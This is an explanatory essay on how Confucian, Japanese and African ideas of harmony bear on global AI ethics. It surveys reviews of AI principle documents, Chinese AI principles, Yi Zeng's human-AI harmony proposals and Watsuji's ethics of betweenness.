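# Confucian, Japanese and African ideas of harmony in global AI ethics

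## What is AI ethics being asked to learn from traditions of harmony?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, govern and use artificial intelligence, and of how AI systems themselves ought to behave. The second part is called machine ethics. It covers how a machine should make morally significant decisions, such as what a care robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. Much of AI ethics deals only with the duties of people and institutions. For example, a rule might require a hospital to tell patients when software has read their scans. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a review of national and international AI declarations, makes the same division and calls the human side "roboethics".

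Much of the public work in AI ethics consists of statements of principles, in which a government, company, professional body or campaign group lists the values it thinks AI should respect and briefly explains each. These statements nearly always lack legal force. The principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, are typical. Principle 1.2, as revised in May 2024 and quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), calls for respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" and includes fairness and privacy under that heading. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation in 2021 that also stresses human rights and dignity, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

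Some philosophers and officials think such lists leave out harmony, which is central to Confucian, Japanese and African traditions. Harmony here means, roughly, a good relation among different parties that adjust to one another, but the traditions differ in how they understand it. The Confucian term is *he* (和). The Japanese *wa* uses the same character but has its own history. Ubuntu, a southern African ethic, starts from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Proponents argue that any AI principles meant for the whole world should draw on these traditions as well as on individual rights. How much that would change depends on what the existing principles contain, which several teams have tallied.

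### What the reviews counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) investigated whether a global agreement on AI ethics was forming. They gathered guidelines from four online lists, checked the first 200 Google results for each of six search phrases, and searched the reference lists of the documents they found. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two grouped the tags into themes.

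Eleven themes emerged from the 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six themes each appeared in fewer than half of the documents: beneficence (doing good) in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13, and solidarity, the least common, in 6.

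Solidarity is the nearest thing on that list to a communal value, but only six documents invoke it, and it is a rough stand-in for harmony. In those documents it mostly means a safety net for people who lose work to automation, or sharing AI's benefits widely enough to keep society from splitting. The only East Asian document that Jobin and colleagues cite under solidarity is a South Korean government plan, which is concerned with the safety net. Some communal concern is also counted elsewhere, since the coders filed "common good" and "peace" under beneficence. In one of the solidarity documents, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, comes close to the harmony critics' point when it warns that data practices focused on individuals may weaken solidarity in favour of "radical individualism".

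The United States produced 20 of the documents and the United Kingdom 14, together more than a third. Japan produced four. The table of issuers lists no African or South American country in its own right, and no Chinese organisation. Jobin and colleagues were themselves worried about this imbalance, and wrote that cross-national harmonisation should not come at the cost of "cultural and moral pluralism".

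A team working mainly in Brazil tried to do better with a larger sample. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, merged two public collections, added the results of their own web searches and reached 200 documents from 37 countries. Each team member read and coded a share, and one person then went over everything. The leading principles were much the same, with reliability and safety now among the top five. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a later re-analysis, found transparency in 82.5 per cent of the 200 guidelines, reliability in 78 per cent and fairness in 75.5 per cent, against 19.5 per cent for labour rights. (It also gives the number of countries as 46, which suggests how much these tallies depend on who does the tallying.)

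Corrêa and colleagues began with a list of principles that included solidarity, but it is not among their final 17. They gave a principle its own heading only if it appeared more than ten times and did not fit under another. "Cooperation" kept its heading, but it refers to joint projects among developers and the sharing of code and data rather than communal life.

Doubling the sample did little to widen its geographic range. The United States supplied 58 documents, the United Kingdom 24, China 11, Japan 8, Latin America 7 and Africa one. This is partly because both teams searched only in European languages, so a Chinese or Japanese text could be included only if somebody had translated it. The counts also leave out work that was not published as a "guideline". Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states already had data-protection and privacy laws, and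 that African scholars were writing about AI ethics. So the counts are good evidence about guidelines but poor evidence about what people in Africa or East Asia think.

When the team sorted the principles by continent, Europe and North America had the same top five. The only change in Asia was that beneficence and non-maleficence moved just ahead of accountability, by 74 per cent to 70. If Asian drafters were working from a distinctive ethic of harmony, it was not visible in the headings they chose.

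Both reviews are now dated. Almost two thirds of the documents in the larger one are from 2017 to 2019. The more recent *Ethics Without Teeth?* covers 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national. Societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy were common to every region, while transparency and security varied. However, a single researcher coded the declarations and chose the countries for their prominence in earlier comparative studies, including these two reviews, so this is hardly an independent check. "Societal well-being" is also less communal than it sounds, because the researcher counted phrases such as "do no harm" under the well-being headings.

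National AI strategies, in which governments set out what they want from the technology, complicate the idea that individual rights crowd community out of global AI policy, because rights are scarce in them too. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 strategies, all in English. Ethical use of AI appeared in 68, but human rights appeared as a goal in only 23, and human dignity and diversity each appeared as a principle in fewer than 35. The dominant goals were economic: 61 strategies aimed to build national capacity and 59 to make the country a leader in AI.

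### The complaint about shared words and separate persons

Critics of the convergence claim that people use the same words to mean different things, and that AI ethics usually starts from the separate individual, whatever the wording. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The reviews already support the claim about words. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents diverged on how to interpret each principle, why it matters, whom and what it covers, and how to put it into practice. Corrêa and colleagues give an example. In a policy paper from the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for everyone, whereas in the principles of New Zealand's AI Forum it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A company could satisfy the New Zealand version by doing nothing. But neither text is Confucian, Japanese or African,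 so "fairness" can be ambiguous even without a clash of traditions.

In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) argues that traditions add to the ambiguity of values such as fairness, which people may arrive at through equal rights in Western ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought, or divine justice in Islamic law. This is a philosopher's sketch. *Lost in Translation*, an interview study by Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), comes closer to observation. It asked 14 experts in 10 countries to define five familiar values, including fairness and privacy, "based on your cultural context". Many of the answers were relational. Privacy was something that families and communities negotiate together, and transparency was more a basis for trust than a matter of technical disclosure. One participant said of fairness that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access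 it".

These answers show that the words can carry other meanings for people who know both AI and a local culture well, but not how common those meanings are. The sample is tiny and includes nobody from China, Japan or Korea, and asking people for a definition from their own culture invites distinctive answers. The remark about access is also not especially communal, since a liberal egalitarian could have made it.

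The claim about individualism is more fundamental, since it would stand even if everyone agreed on definitions. Metz (2014), in *Harmonizing global ethics in the future*, defines an ethic as individualist if what makes a being matter morally is something internal to it, with no essential connection to anyone else. For followers of Kant, this is the capacity for autonomy or reason. For utilitarians, it is the capacity for pleasure and pain or for satisfied preferences. Utilitarians add these states up across a population, but each state belongs to one individual. The economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach asks what people are able to do and be, but it leaves the list of capabilities to democratic debate, so the list may not include any that involve other people.

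Metz's target was English-language philosophy about global justice. Dotan (2022) turns to AI guidelines in *Global AI Ethics*, citing Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman, who examined the principle that AI should protect human autonomy. One influential formulation of this principle gives individuals a right to decide for themselves about the treatment they receive. Carman and Rosman reply that in many African cultures such decisions are communal and may involve relatives and figures of authority. They ask for the principle to be adapted sensitively rather than dropped.

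A right to decide for yourself includes the right to decide with your family, so the autonomy principle ordinarily forbids nothing that Carman and Rosman describe. The conflict arises when the patient and the family disagree and somebody has to make the final decision. Jobin and colleagues found that a few guidelines include the right to form relationships with other people as part of autonomy. The principle appears in 34 of the 84 documents they reviewed, so it is common but hardly the foundation of all the others.

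A better example for the critics may be one in which nobody's autonomy is at stake. Dotan reports work by Angie Abdilla and colleagues on Aboriginal Australian traditions in which a person must avoid speaking to or exchanging goods with their in-laws. A smart fridge that shares food around a household could break this rule without anyone noticing. Asking each user for consent separately might not catch the problem, because the rule depends on how the users are related to each other.

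### Relational ethics, pluralism and relativism

The critics' alternative is relational ethics, meaning any ethics that locates basic moral value in relationships and not only in separate individuals. It is easily confused with what Metz calls holism, the view that moral status belongs to groups, such as peoples or cultures. On Metz's relational view, by contrast, an individual can matter without belonging to any group, but matters because of how they can interact with others, for instance by caring for them or receiving their care.

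If a town replaces its home helpers with a monitoring system for old people, an individualist will ask whether each old person agreed and is better off, while a holist will ask how the change affects the town. Someone who starts from relationships will also ask what happens to the tie between an old woman and the helper who came every morning, and will count its end as a loss even if she consented and her health improves. A sensible individualist would care about that tie too, but as a cause of the woman's well-being. Whether the two views differ in more than their explanations depends on cases where losing the tie does not make her worse off. Metz says there is no space to defend harmony systematically as a fundamental value, and asks only that theorists stop neglecting it.

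Taking several traditions seriously is a further commitment, and it can take two forms that people often confuse. Cultural pluralism is the view that several moral traditions deserve a hearing and that some of their differences are reasonable. Relativism is the view that moral claims are true or binding only within a culture. Suppose two neighbouring families each have a grown daughter with a job offer in another city. One daughter decides alone, while the other consults her parents and grandparents and gives their opinion real weight. Pluralists and relativists can accept both arrangements. But if the second daughter's parents locked her in until she turned the job down, and their community approved, a pluralist could still say that this was wrong, even for them, whereas a relativist could say only that it was wrong by some other community's standards.

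The case for harmony in global AI ethics is hard to reconcile with relativism. If moral claims bind only within a culture, people in Brussels or California have no reason to learn from Confucius. Metz argues that relational ideas have something substantial to contribute to debates everyone shares, which makes sense only if a tradition's claims can be true outside its own culture.

Younas also rejects relativism, along with the universalism that takes Western liberal principles as the baseline, and proposes that cultures produce ethical meaning together as they meet. As evidence, Younas cites the overlap among more than a hundred sets of AI principles from different countries. The counts show that this overlap exists, but copying would explain it as well as joint authorship would, and Younas notes that many of the frameworks cite or echo one another.

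There is some evidence that Chinese scholarship on AI ethics borrows from the West and does not present a purely Chinese view. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined which guidelines Chinese scholars cite in discussing AI ethics. Of the 110 papers that cited any, more than half cited European ones, and 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Thirty-seven cited the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

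The other labels need the same care. "Western" covers Kantians and utilitarians, who disagree widely. It also covers the ethics of care, which Metz recognises as close to a relational view, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose list of ten basic capabilities includes affiliation with other people. "Confucian" covers both those who have read the tradition's hierarchies as demanding unconditional obedience and the larger number today who read them as demanding reciprocity. "African" covers a whole continent, and Metz deliberately leaves the more contested matters out of his summary of its ethics. Japan is often left out. Metz counts it among the relational societies of East Asia but, for want of space, describes only Confucianism.

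## What does harmony mean in Confucian ethics, and what does it ask of AI?

In a famous line from the *Analects*, a collection of sayings by Confucius and his followers, Confucius contrasts the *junzi*, a morally cultivated person, with the petty person (13.23). The *junzi* harmonises (*he*) but does not seek sameness (*tong*, 同), while the petty person does the reverse. Confucius does not explain the difference between harmony and sameness there, but a minister named Yanzi does in the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle that also belongs to the Confucian canon.

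Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013), a teacher's blog post, reprints the exchange in David Schaberg's translation. The Duke of Qi remarks that only Ju, one of his ministers, is in harmony with him. Yanzi answers that Ju is merely the same as the duke. He compares harmony to a stew, in which the cook combines fish and meat with water, salt and plum, strengthening what is weak and toning down what is too strong. A minister should do the same for a ruler, pointing out any faults in a plan the duke approves so that it improves, and speaking up for anything good in a plan he rejects. Ju always agrees with the duke, which Yanzi compares to seasoning water with water, a dish nobody would eat.

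The ingredients complement each other because they differ. A chatbot that approves of every plan its user proposes would be a poor adviser for the same reason Ju was.

The comparison to a stew has a weakness, though, because the cook decides when the stew is too salty and the ingredients play no part in the decision. Yanzi recommends correction because it keeps government calm and leaves the people with no desire to struggle, but he does not discuss whether the people may correct anyone.

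The philosopher Chenyang Li builds a general account of harmony from passages like this one. In *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination*, Li (2020) argues that harmony needs at least two parties with different dispositions. Their differences produce tension, which may turn into conflict but also limits what each party can do and pushes them to coordinate. As they coordinate, they change one another, and if this goes well, each ends up better able to flourish. Li treats harmony as a process because it lasts only as long as the parties keep renewing it. He also holds that it comes in degrees.

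Li's example of "active" harmony is a married couple who each take a fair share of the burdens and benefits and keep adjusting to each other. A fair share is what each is due over the long run, not necessarily half of everything. Li contrasts this with passive harmony, in which people live side by side in peace and leave each other alone. The Daoist philosopher Laozi imagined two neighboring countries whose people could hear each other's roosters and dogs but never had dealings with each other. Li prefers that to fighting but ranks it well below active harmony.

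This account is a modern reconstruction. Li acknowledges that neither Confucius nor Mencius, the next great Confucian, elaborated on harmony, and takes much of the detail from other classics. The idea is also older than Confucius. Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, traces an early version to Shi Bo, a minister of the Western Zhou dynasty, which ended in 771 BC. The classics also describe harmony without visible tension. In the *Book of Rites*, a ruler and ministers who listen to music together cannot help respecting one another. A reader who started with that passage might conclude that harmony mostly means everyone feeling calm.

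Li argues that many Western readers, influenced by the sociologist Max Weber's interpretation, took Confucian harmony to mean fitting into a fixed cosmic order. Other specialists support Li's alternative. The philosopher David Wong (2025), in *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State*, also finds room in the early texts for disagreement and contest. *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) argues that harmony and freedom of thought can support each other, while recognising that they may always come into conflict.

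### Ritual and the making of a person

Harmony in daily life is mostly between relatives, colleagues and friends. The classics name five basic relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger brother, and friend and friend. Each role comes with duties. A father should be caring and a son filial, and an older brother should be gentle and a younger one respectful.

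Ritual, *li* (禮) in Chinese, guides people in carrying out these duties. The word covers funerals and sacrifices but also everyday manners, such as how to receive a guest. The *Analects* records that Confucius would not sit down unless his mat was straight. His disciple You Ruo called harmony the most precious thing ritual achieves. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, argued that people naturally pursue their own interests and that without ritual they would compete until society fell into disorder.

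In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Pak-Hang Wong (hereafter "Wong", not to be confused with David Wong) explains that ritual works partly as a shared language. Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Epley, Wong imagines one community where people who need help ask for it, and another where they expect others to notice. Someone from the first could neglect a neighbour from the second without meaning to. Practising ritual also trains people's feelings, much as drills train a tennis player's strokes, until they respond considerately without thinking. Graceful manners also make people more agreeable to one another, so they have less to quarrel about.

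On the Confucian view that Wong describes, the purpose of this practice is to become a person, which human beings do by learning to treat others as their relationships require. They are not born persons, and they never finish becoming them. "Person" in this sense is an achievement, as "musician" is. It would be a bad test of whose life deserves protection, since a newborn has achieved nothing yet, but it makes sense as a description of what people should try to become.

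### Wong's Confucian ethics of technology

Since 2011 Wong has tried to turn these ideas into a way of assessing technology. The starting points are dao, harmony and personhood.

Dao means "the Way", both the principle that orders the universe and the right way for people to live. Western theories usually separate the right (what duty requires) from the good (what makes a life go well) and give priority to one of them. Wong argues that Confucians neither separate nor rank the two, because dao covers both. Anyone who assesses a product by dao must therefore consider both whether it is permissible and what sort of life it helps people to lead.

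Wong's description of dao is hard to reconcile with Li's account. If one principle orders the universe, then harmony seems to mean fitting into an order that already exists, which is the reading Li rejects. Wong avoids this problem by treating the metaphysics as optional. Following the Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming, Wong takes dao to stand for the possibility of learning to be more fully human through a widening circle of relationships. This makes the idea easier for a secular engineer to accept, but dao then provides a broad question and loses the authority of Heaven.

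Harmony becomes relevant when the right and the good conflict. Neither automatically takes priority, so people have to find the best arrangement for the particular case and then keep adjusting the relations between themselves, their society and the technology. Wong accepts that this produces no final answers and compares it to a skill that people learn by practice.

The Confucian idea of personhood draws attention to people's roles. A technology can help or hinder people in doing what their roles require, and it can also change what a role involves. With online friendship, for example, Wong would start from what friends owe each other and ask whether they can fulfil those obligations online. Other philosophers have asked what conditions a friendship must meet and whether an online one can meet them.

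Wong's later chapter adds ritual, and with it manner, or how people do things. It draws on the philosopher Joel Kupperman's criticism of "big moment ethics", which concentrates on rare, dramatic choices such as whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Most of life involves no such choices, and much of what matters in it is manner. A child who mutters "thank you" under protest, for example, says the right words without thanking anyone. Wong argues that ethicists of technology have paid too little attention to manner, even those who study how people use devices every day.

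Wong's assessment has to be repeated, because the relationships keep changing, and it has to include the people on the receiving end, because they can tell whether a gesture came across as care. A conventional review, by contrast, compares a product with a standard, such as the balance of benefits and harms or a list of rights, and then approves or rejects it. Wang and Wong (2021) name the goal "harmonious technology and harmonious technological practices" in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a collection on the subject.

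### A monitoring system in an old woman's home

Wong's main example is a study by Ike Kamphof of carers who used motion sensors in the homes of elderly clients. The carers used the sensors in different ways and worked out with the clients what privacy should mean, so that they could respect it and still keep watch. Wong thinks Kamphof was right to look at how the carers used the system, and would also look at how people in the wider community normally show care and whether the sensors help or interfere with that.

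Suppose a company sells AI software that learns when an 85-year-old woman usually gets up, and alerts her daughter and the care agency if she isn't up by then. Someone judging the product by its consequences would check whether it detects falls sooner, how many false alarms it raises and what it costs. Someone concerned with rights would check whether the woman agreed to it, who can see the data and whether she can switch it off. Suppose also that the product passes both tests.

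A Confucian assessor would still want to know what has happened to the daughter, who used to telephone her mother every morning and now looks at a green tick on her phone before going to work. In *Analects* 2.7, Confucius complains that people think they are good children if they keep their parents fed, but dogs and horses are fed too, and what parents are owed is respect. Checking the tick is like feeding a parent, because it attends only to her physical needs. The system has helped the daughter to be a daughter if she still calls and the two of them can now talk about something other than whether her mother has fallen, but not if the calls stop, however safe her mother is.

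The carer's manner matters too. If she arrives and announces that the old woman was up at three in the morning, she may sound like a guard. In a community where people hint at their troubles, she might do better to ask how the night was and wait. The assessment also has to continue after installation. If the old woman starts getting up at seven only to avoid setting off an alert, when she would rather lie in, she is doing all the adjusting and the arrangement needs to change.

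An individualist could share most of these worries, as with the town that replaced its home helpers, so a case where the mother doesn't mind is a better test of how the approaches differ. If she has plenty of company, consented freely and never much liked the telephone, nobody is worse off and nobody's rights have been violated. On Wong's approach, we can still ask whether the daughter has stopped doing what a daughter should. Some readers will think this is a real insight, and others will think it is nobody else's business. Either way, starting from relationships can change the verdict here as well as the explanation.

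The approach is also of limited help to a regulator who has to decide about a million homes, because the same product could pass in one family and fail next door. It is more useful to a designer, who could replace the green tick with a reminder to call. Wong sees ritual as both a standard for judging products and a source of ideas for making them. That is why Wong is willing to accept robots that perform caring gestures, provided the gestures fit the community's ways of showing care and the people who receive them see them as caring.

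But if existing manners are the standard, any technology that disrupts them starts at a disadvantage. Wong admits that the approach will be "inherently dismissive and conservative" unless somebody can explain when ritual may change. The chapter also leaves open why non-Confucians should accept ritual as a standard.

### Does an ethic of roles protect those at the top?

Conservatism matters more because most of the traditional roles are unequal, and an ethic of fulfilling one's role favors the people with the better roles. In the *Book of Rites*, a husband is supposed to be "appropriate" and a wife "deferential". Li concedes that Confucianism inherited biased views of women from a patriarchal society, and wants marriage today to be an equal partnership.

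The worry applies directly to AI and data. In *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, observes that Chinese parents routinely have access to their children's personal information to guide and protect them, and that the Chinese state keeps full access to personal data. She connects both to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of family and state. If Confucian roles imply this kind of access, people would have privacy from companies but little from anyone with authority over them.

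Confucians reply that inferiors have a duty to remonstrate, or tell superiors when they are going wrong. Li argues that a minister owes loyalty to the ruler's interests as a ruler. When shortsightedness or selfishness leads the ruler astray, a loyal minister must object, and the ruler must respect the minister and let the minister do the job. Li therefore distinguishes hierarchy from domination, in which one party controls another by force or by spoken or unspoken threats. On this view, Yanzi, who ranked below the duke and told him he was wrong, was in harmony with him, unlike Ju.

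How good this reply is depends partly on why Ju kept agreeing, which Yanzi doesn't explain. The teacher at Frog in a Well thinks Ju was a toady. If so, the problem is Ju's character, and a lecture on remonstrance might help. Li thinks Ju was afraid, which would make the duke's power the problem. Telling Ju he has a duty to speak up would then only add to his worries.

Li recognizes the problem and cites the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people dominate others if they have the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it. By Pettit's standard, a duke who listens to Yanzi still dominates him, because the duke could ignore him at any time. Li grants that the best Confucius could hope for was a benevolent king who chose not to abuse his power, and says that Confucians in a democratic age should look to democratic means instead.

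The duty to remonstrate answers the charge that Confucian ethics demands silent obedience, but it does not show that the tradition can protect the person who speaks. In the case of the sensors, the carer may be the first to notice that the old woman hates them. If the same system logs the carer's visits and the agency can dismiss her at will, she needs a safe way to complain as well as a duty to do so.

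### Harmony in Chinese AI principles

China's best-known official use of "harmony" in AI ethics is in eight principles that a national expert committee on AI governance published on 17 June 2019, too late for Jobin and colleagues to count them. *Translation* (2019), by Stanford University's DigiChina project, renders the first principle as "Harmony and friendliness". Under that heading, the committee asks developers to aim for humanity's common well-being, conform to human values, promote "human-machine harmony", safeguard society's security, respect human rights and prevent misuse. The other principles cover fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile" governance.

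None of this depends on Confucian argument. The committee mentions no classic, role or ritual, and does not explain what harmony between a human and a machine would be. Developers would have had nearly the same duties if the heading had been "Benefit to humanity". The seventh principle comes closest to harmony without sameness, though it does not use the word "harmony". There the committee calls for a broad international consensus that fully respects each country's own principles and practices.

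Fung sees more Confucianism in the document. Fung writes that its emphasis on harmony is "clearly informed" by the Confucian value, which Fung describes as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict. Fung also finds that the document's grammar differs from that of the European Union's expert group, which wrote that AI must be fair and that processes must be transparent. The Chinese committee asked developers to keep improving transparency and, in Fung's rendering, to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". On this reading, the European text sets conditions, while the Chinese text describes an ideal that people approach gradually.

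The evidence for this reading is thin, though the idea of harmony as a process makes it attractive. In DigiChina's translation, the fairness principle calls for developers to eliminate bias and discrimination, without the qualifier "as much as possible". The transparency principle does call for continuous improvement, but committees everywhere use such wording when they want to encourage an industry without binding it. Fung's idea of harmony, in which people avoid conflict, is also nearly the opposite of Li's, in which they need some tension.

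There is a simpler explanation for the word. Li noted in 2008 that the Chinese government had made social harmony a key mark of its platform, and Fung says that the leadership has again promoted the "harmonious society" as part of national identity. So by 2019 a committee could have taken the term from current politics without opening the *Analects*. (The political use has made the word notorious as well: Li reports that in China "having been harmonized" now means having suffered government interference.)

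In some later Chinese texts, harmony mainly concerns nature. *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology* (2023), a draft for public comment, lists "Harmony and symbiosis" among its values, on the grounds that life, the environment and ecosystems depend on one another. Tsinghua University's *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (2022) call for AI development to move away from putting humans at the centre. Li describes a parallel in classical Confucianism, where humanity works with Heaven and Earth to keep the universe in harmony, but someone could arrive at the same principles without drawing on Confucian ideas.

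Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, connects AI to Confucian harmony more explicitly than any other Chinese author. Zeng was lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which leading research institutes released with an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles appeared in 2018. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared them with 26 other sets by searching for keywords on ten topics, including fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. The harmonious principles touched on eight of the ten, without much detail. A single keyword counted as covering a topic, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the principles require, but it does suggest that most of their subject matter was standard.

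Zeng's programme stands apart because it includes future AI, alongside humans, in the harmony. Zeng and colleagues complain that existing principles concentrate on "human-centered" design, and propose a harmonious design that treats both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". By contrast, a document in their collection from the engineering body IEEE states that AI should always be subordinate to human judgement and control.

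In slides for the talk *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) traces this idea of harmony to Confucius and extends it from the self, the family and the government to relations between countries and then between humans and AI. Zeng presents *wa* and ubuntu alongside it, with the motto "Be in harmony, yet be different!", which is close to a translation of *Analects* 13.23.

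Extending harmony to AI needs an argument that the classics cannot supply. In Li's account, a party to harmony gets its due and has a chance to flourish. This applies to people and perhaps to ecosystems, but it is much less clear what a piece of software is due. Zeng includes AI because of a forecast. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), by Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, predicts the creation of intelligent life that matches or exceeds human intelligence, after which humans will probably no longer be at the top. This forecast gives people of any tradition who accept it reason to think about how to live with such beings. But nothing in Confucius requires people to harmonise with tools, which is how anyone who rejects the forecast will see AI.

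Confucian thought may contribute more to the relationship Zeng wants between humans and AI. In the later slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng argues that human values must also adapt, and that bringing humans into line with the future will be harder than bringing AI into line with humans. Work on AI alignment usually aims to make AI adjust to people. In Li's account both sides change, which gives Zeng's demand some Confucian support. On the same account, humans would also have to get their due, and it would be domination if more powerful AI systems dictated the terms.

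The 2020 slides also describe a real case, in which Chinese food-delivery apps used algorithms to set riders' delivery times. If some riders went faster, the system required the same of the others and fined those who could not keep up, so riders broke traffic rules and risked their lives. Zeng attributes this to software that does not understand what speeding up means to a rider, or what it means to kill someone. Yanzi and Li suggest a different explanation, that riders had to adjust to an algorithm that never adjusted to them, and nobody with a duty to listen asked them what was wrong with the plan.

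## What do Japanese ideas of harmony ask of AI, and how distinctive are they?

Discussions of *wa* usually start with the Seventeen-Article Constitution, which an eighth-century chronicle attributes to the regent Prince Shōtoku and dates to 604. It consists mostly of instructions to officials, such as to arrive at court early, leave late and judge lawsuits without taking bribes. According to EBSCO's *Regency of Shōtoku Taishi*, some scholars think it dates from decades after the prince's death, and its political ideas came from Chinese Confucianism. So *wa* was partly imported from the start, though it later mixed with Shinto, Japan's native religion, and with a strong concern for politeness.

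*Prince Shotoku and the Japanese Seventeen-Article Constitution* reprints the text in W. G. Aston's translation. Article 1 asks people to value harmony and avoid "wanton opposition", on the grounds that most people are partisan and few are wise, but sound views win acceptance when superiors and inferiors are on good terms and discuss their business amicably. Article 17 adds that nobody should decide an important matter alone. Article 6 tells officials to correct the wrongs they see and warns that flatterers can bring down a state. Yanzi had the same worry about Ju.

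Other articles favor obedience and conformity. Article 3 compares the lord to Heaven and the vassal to Earth, and predicts ruin if the vassal does not comply. Article 10 first says that people's hearts have different leanings, that neither side in a dispute is certainly wise or foolish, and that nobody should resent disagreement. But it ends by advising readers to follow the multitude even when they alone may be right, which is *tong*, or sameness, in the terms of the Confucian classics.

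If a hospital were considering buying diagnostic software, managers acting in the spirit of Article 17 would consult the nurses first. A nurse who alone distrusted the software would then, in the spirit of Article 10, go along with everyone else. Konishi and colleagues interviewed Japanese nurses about *wa* in a study published in 2009 and found that they often disagreed with doctors or hospital rules but kept quiet because of rank or seniority. Some had learned to object politely and calmly, so *wa* does not have to mean silence. Whether it means silence in a given hospital probably depends on how nurses who speak up are treated.

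### Existing between people

The philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō (1889–1960) gave the best-known modern account of Japanese ideas of community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watsuji Tetsurō* explains that he started from *ningen*, the ordinary Japanese word for a human being. Its first character means "person" and its second means "between" or "space". Watsuji took this to show that a human being is always both an individual and a member of groups. *Aidagara*, or "betweenness", is his term for the network of relationships in which people meet as parents, neighbors or colleagues. People are born into this network and cannot step outside it. Even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, kept using an inherited language and building things in ways he had learned from others.

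Watsuji's claim does not depend on the etymology, which proves little about human nature. He also did not want the group to absorb its members. One of his examples is *renga*, linked verse in which several poets each add a verse to the one before. A self-centered poet distorts the poem, while poets who only follow other people's suggestions leave it lifeless. *Renga* is a better model of harmony among equals than Yanzi's stew, because the poets make the adjustments themselves, whereas the stew needed a cook to decide when it was too salty.

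Watsuji also described ethical life as a double movement. People become individuals by rejecting some demand of their group, such as the family religion. They then become fully ethical by giving up that separateness and acting for others without thinking of themselves. This second step sounds admirable when it means helping a sick friend or a hungry neighbor, but less obviously so when the group that someone left was treating them badly.

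Watsuji counted roads, postal routes, newspapers and broadcasts among the things that connect people, and Osler and Krueger (2021), in *Taking Watsuji online*, argue that his analysis anticipated the ways people now express themselves through technology. His approach also suggests examining how AI affects the connections between people. Suppose two sisters who write to each other every week both start letting a chatbot draft their letters. Each receives a better letter than before, so an assessor who considered the sisters separately might find nothing wrong. Someone following Watsuji would ask how much of the correspondence is still between the two of them.

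*Kyōsei*, "living together", extends this concern from other people to nature and machines. In 2009 Japan's state science agency began funding research on "human-harmonized" information technology for a "convivial society", in which people would live in harmony with the information systems around them. In one project, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and colleagues put a robot in an elementary school for a distant classmate to control. The classmate became more involved in the group through the robot than through communication tools that had no body. The robot was useful because it helped children to be together, and nobody had to treat it as a companion.

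Companies use the idea more loosely. NTT, the telecommunications company, looks forward to a society in which humans and AI coexist, and bases its sustainability charter on "Self as We", a principle that it hopes will bring harmony between people, nature, objects and technologies. But *kyōsei* is also the biological term for symbiosis, which includes parasitism. An app that keeps a teenager awake until two in the morning coexists with her in this sense. "Coexistence" doesn't specify how each party should be treated, whereas Chenyang Li's account of Confucian harmony at least requires that each get its due.

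### Harmony in the service of the state

Those terms were once very harsh. In the mid-1930s Japan's Ministry of Education commissioned prominent academics to write an official account of the *kokutai*, or national essence. *Selections from the Kokutai no Hongi*, Columbia University's excerpts for teachers, records a first printing of 300,000 copies in March 1937 and a total of more than two million. The academics claimed to find a spirit of harmony throughout Japanese history. They wrote that individualists could cooperate and even make sacrifices, but could never achieve "true harmony", because people who assert their own egos end up in conflict. To them, loyalty meant following the emperor without question, and a subject who died for him had only cast aside his "little self", not really sacrificed himself.

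Watsuji's philosophy could lead to a similar place. If ethical life ends with giving oneself up to a whole, it matters greatly what that whole is, and Watsuji held that the state was its highest form so far. In 1943 he published a study of reverence for the emperor, and in 1944 he wrote on the way of the loyal subject and on the American character, contrasting a Japanese readiness for self-sacrifice with what he took to be Western selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds his main fault in moving too easily from describing how Japanese people behaved to recommending it. It also credits him with rejecting, in the third volume of his *Ethics*, the idea that any nation has found the one right path or may assimilate another. But that volume came out in 1949, so it is weak evidence of what he thought before Japan's defeat.

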